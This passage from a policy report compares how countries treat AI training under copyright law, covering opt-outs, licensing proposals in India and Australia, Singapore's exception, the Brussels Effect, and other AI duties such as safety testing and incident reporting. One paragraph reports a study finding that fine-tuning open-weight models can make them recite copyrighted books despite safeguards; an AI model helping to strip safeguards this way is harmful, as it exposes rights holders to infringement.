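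Staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing several large models, hardware for 47–65% and energy for 2–6%, according to estimates that Peukert cites. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add only 2–6% to the total. Energy supply can still determine where a model is trained, because a data centre needs a large enough grid connection whatever the price. Staff are expensive but don't need to live near the processors, as Google DeepMind shows.

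Copyright risk does not determine where most frontier developers train. Training carries less of that risk in Japan than in the United States, but most of them train in places such as the United States, which has far more of the chips, data centres and investment they need. Developers also train leading models in China, although its Copyright Law contains no exception for training.

A strict copyright law can probably rule a country out more easily than a permissive one can attract developers. The UK government thinks that even a broad exception would not bring frontier training to Britain unless other barriers, such as energy costs, also fell. In a survey it cites, about a third of British AI start-ups were considering a move. Over 25% gave better funding and access to a larger market as reasons, while just over 10% gave regulation of any kind. Nobody appears to have published a study tracking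 where companies trained before and after a country changed its copyright law, which would be better evidence.

### Who can afford each choice

Large developers can combine all five choices. They can spread the cost of an opt-out system over many users, pay for a few valuable archives and go to court over the rest. Some also own social media platforms whose terms let them train on users' posts. Most reported licences are between large owners and large developers, so smaller owners and developers usually have to operate without one.

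Start-ups rarely train a general model from scratch, and many small developers fine-tune somebody else's instead. About 70% of British AI companies are micro-businesses, which have fewer than ten employees. Renting processors abroad does not fully solve their copyright problem, because they may already have copied the works in Britain while preparing the data. Moving the whole process abroad is harder for a small company than for a large one such as Google.

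Licensing can suit a start-up better if its product is narrow. A company that builds a tool for vets might need the archives of only three publishers. However, the tool still depends on a general model, and if that model contains memorized works, a start-up that hosts it in Germany may be copying them, even if it licensed all the material it added.

Developers that publish their model's weights cannot recall downloaded copies, even after a court order. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found that fine-tuning can make a model recite copyrighted books despite safeguards, including books by authors whose work was not in the fine-tuning data. Someone who fine-tunes the model could therefore undo the developer's safeguards, perhaps unintentionally.

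Licence terms shift some of this risk to users. Tencent's licence requires users to defend the company against claims that arise from their use of the model, but a student or a bankrupt start-up could cover little of the cost. Excluding a region can also shift regulatory duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. That company would then need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, even though it has never seen the data.

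Paying publishers by use is also impractical for models with open weights, because nobody counts the answers these models give on private computers. The developer would need a lump-sum licence instead. A publisher may charge more for that or refuse, since anyone could run the model and it might repeat the publisher's archive.

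## Common rules for copyright and for other parts of AI regulation

Developers would have less need to choose between countries if governments agreed on one rule for training. Agreement on copyright is possible, since more than 180 countries belong to the Berne Convention. But Berne and the later treaties mostly set minimum protection for owners and let each country write its own exceptions within the three-step test. To have a common rule for training, countries would also have to agree on an exception or agree not to have one.

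### Five routes to a common rule

| Route | What would become uniform | Who would have to agree | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new treaty | The training exception itself | Most of the world's governments | Many countries already have incompatible rules |
| Trade agreements | The copyright laws of the countries that sign | Two or more governments | They usually protect owners and leave exceptions optional |
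| Shared opt-out signals | The way owners object | Standards bodies, websites and companies that run crawlers | Some countries give the objection no legal effect |
| Mutual recognition | The treatment of models trained under another country's rules | Governments that trust each other's laws | Developers could choose the most permissive country |
| Payment schemes | Who pays, on what basis and to whom | National legislatures and collecting societies | Owners lose the right to refuse |

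A treaty would probably come from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents. WIPO's Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 shows that countries can agree on a compulsory exception, since it requires them to allow copies of books in formats that blind people can read. That exception cost publishers little because they sold few such copies, whereas an exception for AI training would affect a market that already brings some of them millions of dollars a year. WIPO's members began discussing a treaty for broadcasters in 1998 and still had none in 2025. Amending the Berne Convention would be even harder, because a single vote against a revision blocks it.

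Trade agreements are quicker because a government can accept a copyright rule in return for benefits such as lower tariffs. Australia and South Korea extended copyright from 50 to 70 years after an author's death under agreements with the United States. The United States could not easily use trade agreements to spread a rule on AI training, because its own courts have not settled one.

The shared robots.txt signal came into use without legislation because four large companies were willing to support it. Developers in any country can use it to read an owner's objection, but a developer in Japan can still legally train on the work.

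Under mutual recognition, the EU would accept a model whose developer had followed Japanese law. EU copyright law already contains small versions of this idea. If one member state classifies a book as an orphan work because nobody can find its copyright owner, the other member states must do the same. The 2019 directive also treats a university's online teaching as taking place only in the university's country. A similar rule could treat training as taking place only where the developer is based. That might work among countries with similar laws, but between the EU and Japan it would let a developer avoid European opt-outs by moving to Japan. Territoriality already protects most foreign training from European copyright claims, so the EU would mainly be giving up the AI Act's conditions for selling models in the EU.

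Payment schemes need coordination even if each country runs its own. If thirty countries each charged a developer 1% of its worldwide revenue, the developer would owe 30% of that revenue, compared with at most 1% if each country charged only for revenue from its own users. Under the treaty principle of national treatment, governments also have to pay foreign copyright owners on the same terms as domestic ones. A small country might then send most of the money abroad, because most of the works in a training collection come from elsewhere.

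### India, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore

A common copyright exception would have to settle whether owners can refuse the use of their works and whether they are paid for it. Governments are far apart on both points, as examples from four countries outside the EU show.

| Country | Rule or proposal | Can the owner refuse? | Is the owner paid? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
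| India | Proposed statutory licence | No | Yes | No bill, and a court has provisionally found training lawful without payment |
| United Kingdom | Existing law, which probably requires a licence for commercial training | Yes | If the owner agrees a price | The government has not proposed a replacement |
| Australia | Proposed schemes combining payment with an opt-out | Only by protecting the work digitally | Some owners are | Under consultation, with no published bill |
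| Singapore | Exception for computational data analysis | No | No | In force since November 2021 |

In December 2025 a committee led by India's industry department proposed a mandatory blanket licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and would pay royalties set under the law. The committee promised a second working paper within two months, but it had not appeared by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a lobby group for copyright owners, says the plan stalled after opposition from the US government, creators and technology companies.

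The Delhi High Court has meanwhile taken a different approach. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI while ANI's lawsuit continues. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge provisionally found training on the articles to be fair dealing, India's exception for purposes such as private use and research. The finding weakens the advice to assume that Indian law forbids unlicensed mining. The judge reasoned that developing a language model would be uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. That is a good argument against making developers negotiate each licence, but not against the committee's plan, which would replace all those licences with one.

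Bansal also held that Indian law applied because OpenAI's use involved access to ANI's content from India. OpenAI appealed against that part of the ruling on 21 November, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). It argues that accessing content alone does not infringe copyright and that it trained its models entirely abroad. ANI replies that training begins with taking articles from its website in India. The appeal was due to be heard on 5 December. If the courts keep Bansal's view on territory but reject his view on fair dealing, developers could face Indian claims over models trained in California. India's licence would also need to cover training abroad to raise much money, because a royalty only on copying in India would give developers a reason to copy elsewhere.

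The British government had favoured a copyright exception with an opt-out, but announced on 18 March 2026 that this was no longer its preferred option. Seven months later, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, wrote that the government had yet to set out what regulation it intended. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asks which minister is now responsible. The government is reviewing the tools creators can use to control their work online. According to Phelan's petition page, *Protect creators' rights*, it has promised to consider best practice on disclosing training data as part of that review, which is less than the legal duty to disclose that the petition requests.

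Australia has changed direction more visibly. Its Attorney-General's Department ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025 and began examining paid collective licensing. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should train on Australian works "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). Two months later, a senator published confidential consultation documents containing two proposals, both of which would let developers train on works unless the owners objected.

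Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two Australian government proposals. Under one, a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any unprotected Australian material. Under the other, the developer would make deals with collecting societies, which could also license works by non-members in the same industry, an arrangement known as extended collective licensing. Under both, creators who wanted to refuse would have to "digitally protect" their work. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) describes one of the options as a central fund for creators, so the details may have changed or been reported inconsistently.

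Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called the plan a mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". She is right about the default, since an owner who does nothing cannot stop the training. But the two proposals would treat that owner differently. If a developer only has to make enough deals, a photographer without a deal may receive nothing. Under extended collective licensing, a collecting society could charge for her pictures and pass on the money, provided it could identify her. Screenrights, an Australian collecting society for film and television, supports extended collective licensing because it could help smaller owners, though Screenrights might also gain business.

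The Digital Creators Coalition argues that the Australian proposals would breach the country's trade agreement with the United States, as well as WIPO treaties and TRIPS. A fund reserved for Australians would be hard to reconcile with national treatment. The rest of the argument is weaker, because Japan and Singapore belong to the same WTO and WIPO treaties and allow training without payment. No government appears to have brought a WTO complaint over either country's rules. Copyright owners can also argue that requiring them to protect a work digitally breaches the Berne Convention, which bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration. The government could answer, as the EU can about its own opt-out, that the requirement only limits an exception to copyright.

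Singapore's exception, in section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, expressly covers using works to improve a computer program. Unlike Japan's, it requires lawful access, so a developer may not bypass a paywall. It also overrides contract terms that forbid such use, which makes it harder for a newspaper to prevent training through its website terms. A treaty based on the European opt-out would require Singapore to let copyright owners opt out, a power its legislature deliberately withheld.

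### When one market's rule spreads without an agreement

Companies sometimes follow one market's rules everywhere even though no treaty requires it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels Effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book of the same name. She identifies five conditions:

1. The market is large enough that companies do not want to leave it.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
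3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
5. Companies cannot cheaply divide their product or production by market.

Bradford calls the last condition non-divisibility. Legal, technical or economic obstacles may keep a company from making a different version of its product for each country. For example, a car maker can fit different number plates for each country, but may not want to build a separate engine for each.

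A developer that intends to stay in a market with a strict rule can either follow that rule everywhere or make a separate version for that market. It should use one version everywhere when the extra cost of applying the rule outside that market (*E*) is less than the cost of making the separate version (*S*).

In the invented example of a company responding to European opt-outs, excluding the works everywhere cost $60 million and excluding them only from a European model cost $20 million. *E*, the extra cost of excluding them everywhere, was therefore $40 million. This was less than *S*, the $90 million cost of another model, so the company should build one model. Limiting a filter for chatbot answers to one country might cost $1 million, while applying it worldwide could block lawful answers worth $5 million. In that case, the company should filter by country.

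The fourth condition explains why copyright law spreads less easily than rules on selling models, since a developer can do its copying elsewhere. Australian law has prevented AI firms from training on Australian content, as Information Age reports, but only when the training takes place in Australia. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, has said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training there while copyright remains an obstacle. The EU's AI Act instead applies to the sale of a model, so a developer that sells to European customers cannot avoid it by moving its servers. Milejska identifies the resulting tension between the EU's ambition to set worldwide standards for AI and the territorial limits of copyright law.

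The EU meets the first two conditions fairly well, with a market of about 450 million people and a regulator that can impose large fines. The third is more complicated, because British law is probably stricter than the European opt-out but has had little effect abroad. It does not set conditions for selling a model trained elsewhere. A strict rule therefore spreads only if it applies to something the developer wants to keep in that market.

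The worldwide support for the new robots.txt signal fits Bradford's account of training data, but European law may not have caused it, since the same companies face American lawsuits and complaints from publishers in many countries. Two of her conditions are also uncertain. If courts decide that European opt-outs do not bind developers that train abroad, the legal pressure to use one strict dataset will largely disappear. Meta also withheld some Llama models, which shows that a company may leave even a large market, although Meta did so mainly because of other rules.

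Answers are much easier to vary by country, so differences between national rules on them are more likely to last. Search engines set a precedent in 2019, when the EU's Court of Justice held that Google did not have to remove links worldwide if a European exercised the right to be forgotten. A chatbot's operator can likewise apply a Hungarian restriction only to users in Hungary, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot. That developer has to build any protection into the weights it publishes, so the rule in one large market may affect the model's answers everywhere.

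### Personal data, safety tests, labels and incident reports

The same comparison is useful for other AI rules, but each duty applies at a different stage.

| Duty | When it applies | Can a developer comply by region? | Do the rules conflict? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in training | Collection, training and use | For its own users' data, but hardly for scraped pages | Occasionally, over deletion and transfers abroad | Data protection authorities and, in the EU, individuals |
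| Safety testing | Before release, and after major changes | Yes, but repeating the same tests is wasteful | Rarely for dangerous abilities, more often for political content | AI regulators and state authorities |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | When somebody generates or publishes it | Easily at first, but files then cross borders | Rarely, though formats differ | AI, internet and media regulators |
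| Incident reporting | After a serious incident | Yes, with a report to each authority | Rarely, though deadlines and definitions differ | AI regulators and state authorities |

**Personal data** rules are the most similar to copyright rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies outside the EU if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Removing someone's data from a trained model is as difficult as removing a newspaper article. But data from a company's own platform are easier to divide by country, because the company knows roughly where its users live. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on European users' public posts at the Irish regulator's request, but continued training on posts from the United States. It started using the European posts in May 2025, after giving users a way to object.

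Most privacy rules differ only in strictness, so leaving a person's data out satisfies all of them. But a duty to delete data can conflict with an order to preserve it. In May 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as evidence in the copyright cases. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for legal claims. A company required to both keep and delete the same conversation needs either an exception or an agreement between authorities. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) describes a draft Indian plan for secure environments in which companies could train on data under privacy safeguards. These environments could reduce the need to send data abroad, but they would not determine which data a company may use.

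Safety testing is better suited to common rules than copyright is. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. If a developer tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the result is useful in every country that receives the same weights. Another government could accept that result or ask for an additional test. Its citizens would lose nothing by this, whereas French publishers would lose the right to refuse the use of their work for AI training if France accepted Japanese copyright rules.

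Developers can still release a model in the United States while they finish the paperwork for Europe. In 2023, Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about two months after a wide release elsewhere. Privacy concerns caused that delay, but a testing rule could have the same effect. Delaying a release costs much less than building a second model, so a European rule on testing might lead to later European releases instead of safer releases everywhere. This is less likely if the test reveals a danger, because the developer then has a reason to fix the model for all its users. China's assessments also cover political content, on which governments want different answers, so those tests are more likely to lead to separate filters or products than to a common standard.

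**Labels** are easy to apply by region, since an operator can add a mark when a user in South Korea requests a picture. But people can share pictures anywhere, and if an American service leaves its pictures unmarked, the owner of a Korean website that receives one cannot reliably tell that AI made it. A common technical format would therefore help even if countries kept different rules about when a visible label is necessary. The EU requires providers to make generated content detectable by machines, and China requires both visible labels and hidden information in the file. One picture can usually meet both sets of requirements. The main difficulty for operators is that websites and editing programs may remove the required information.

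**Incident reports** can go separately to each authority, but the developer has to investigate each incident only once. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting to both authorities by the earlier one. A shared form would save effort and make incidents easier to compare. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework in 2025, but adopting a common form does not oblige a government to share the reports it receives. A company might also have to withhold details of a security flaw from a foreign authority for national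 security reasons.

By Bradford's test, training data and safety tests are the most likely of these to follow one worldwide practice, because both concern the model itself. Companies may exclude the same works everywhere because a second training run is expensive, even if most governments never asked them to. They may share safety tests across countries because a result from one country is useful in another. Companies can easily vary labels and reports by country, so a common practice for these is more likely to need an agreement, but that agreement is also easier to reach.

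### Why copyright may be a poor guide

Copyright is a difficult source of lessons for other parts of AI regulation, partly because private owners enforce it. A regulator can agree to accept another country's safety test, but a government cannot promise that millions of authors will not sue. Harfield counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits in one month, which gives some idea of how hard private enforcement is to coordinate. Each claimant chooses the court and argument that suit their case, and few have any reason to care whether the result is consistent with other countries' laws.

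Copyright is also a form of property, which makes it harder to change. Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition authority, warns that foreign owners could challenge the Australian proposals under the constitution, which allows the federal government to acquire property only "on just terms". The challenge might fail if the payments were fair, but a government that changes an incident-reporting deadline does not face this objection. Treaties also make copyright harder to change. The Berne Convention dates from 1886, and its members have built national laws around it. Rules on testing powerful models are only a few years old, and governments can still change them without compensating anyone for taking away a right.

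Copyright cases also put more money at stake, at least in the United States. After Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, publishers urged British ministers to make AI companies obtain licences for copyrighted works, according to Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*. A company that has to pay that much will change its practices even if no regulator asks it to. By contrast, California's law on frontier models caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Developers may therefore respond less to a weaker duty with no private claimants than they do to copyright law.

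These differences matter less for the AI Act's copyright duties, which the European Commission enforces through the same powers it uses for safety testing. If developers change their training data worldwide because of those duties, that is fairly good evidence of how they respond to European market-access rules. Changes they make because American authors sue them are much weaker evidence. Nobody appears to have separated the two effects. Personal data is the other partial exception, since individuals can claim compensation under the GDPR and national authorities can impose large fines.

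Common rules on copyright would also require governments to divide money between copyright owners and developers, and often between countries. Safety testing also costs money, but most governments benefit if it finds a dangerous model before release. Governments that struggle to agree on copyright would therefore not necessarily struggle as much to agree on safety tests.

### The case for keeping different rules

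Countries can learn from each other's choices. Singapore can test whether a copyright exception that requires no payment attracts developers, and Australia could test whether collecting societies can pay photographers whose work developers copy. If every country adopted the same rule now, nobody could compare the alternatives. A rule adopted early may also be unclear. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's 2019 text and data mining exception covers generative AI, and an international treaty with the same uncertainty would be much harder to amend.

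The Digital Creators Coalition reports that Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended waiting three years before creating AI copyright exemptions. Nasscom, an association of Indian technology companies, also told its government not to intervene before assessing the licensing market. But waiting is not neutral, because it leaves the existing law in place, which favours copyright owners where training requires a licence and developers where it does not.

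Different rules are useful as experiments only if researchers can tell what each one caused. That is difficult when a company trains in the United States, sells the model in Australia and pays publishers in Britain. Singapore's exception could appear not to harm Singaporean newspapers while affecting foreign copyright owners whose works developers copied there. Governments would need comparable figures on licences, authors' incomes and the location of training. Most licensing deals are confidential, and developers reveal little about where they copied particular works.

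The democratic argument against common rules is that voters in different countries may reasonably want different things. A country with many authors and few AI companies may prefer to let authors refuse the use of their work for training, while another may accept lower incomes for some authors in return for cheaper AI services. Technical facts about training don't determine which choice is better. Under common rules, negotiators would make the decision, and a small country's voters might have little influence over the result.

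But companies can also use differences between countries to weaken that choice. Stanciuc (2026, *Australia AI copyright fight*) reports that AI companies, including Anthropic, have linked billions of dollars of data centre investment to an Australian copyright carve-out. Sims says Australia risks becoming a copyright "tax haven". Dean Ormston, head of the music licensing organization APRA AMCOS, accuses the companies of trying to remove the duty to pay "one country at a time". On this view, a common minimum would strengthen democratic choice, because no government would need to fear losing investment to a country with weaker protection.

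The threat may be less serious than it sounds. Anthropic has signed a deal to lease part of a proposed A$32 billion data centre hub in Queensland without waiting for a new copyright law. Information Age reports that the company is expected to run its models there, but not to train them unless the law changes. A country can therefore attract some data centres without allowing unlicensed training, though perhaps not the same ones. There is still little evidence that copyright decides where developers train, so a government that offers an exception could give away copyright owners' rights for less investment than it expected.

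National choices also affect people abroad, who cannot vote out the government that makes them. An Australian exception would apply to British books that a developer copies in Australia, even if Britain still required a licence. All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British group, therefore signed a letter urging Australia not to adopt an opt-out (Creators' Rights Alliance, *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other international organizations had sent a similar letter three days earlier.
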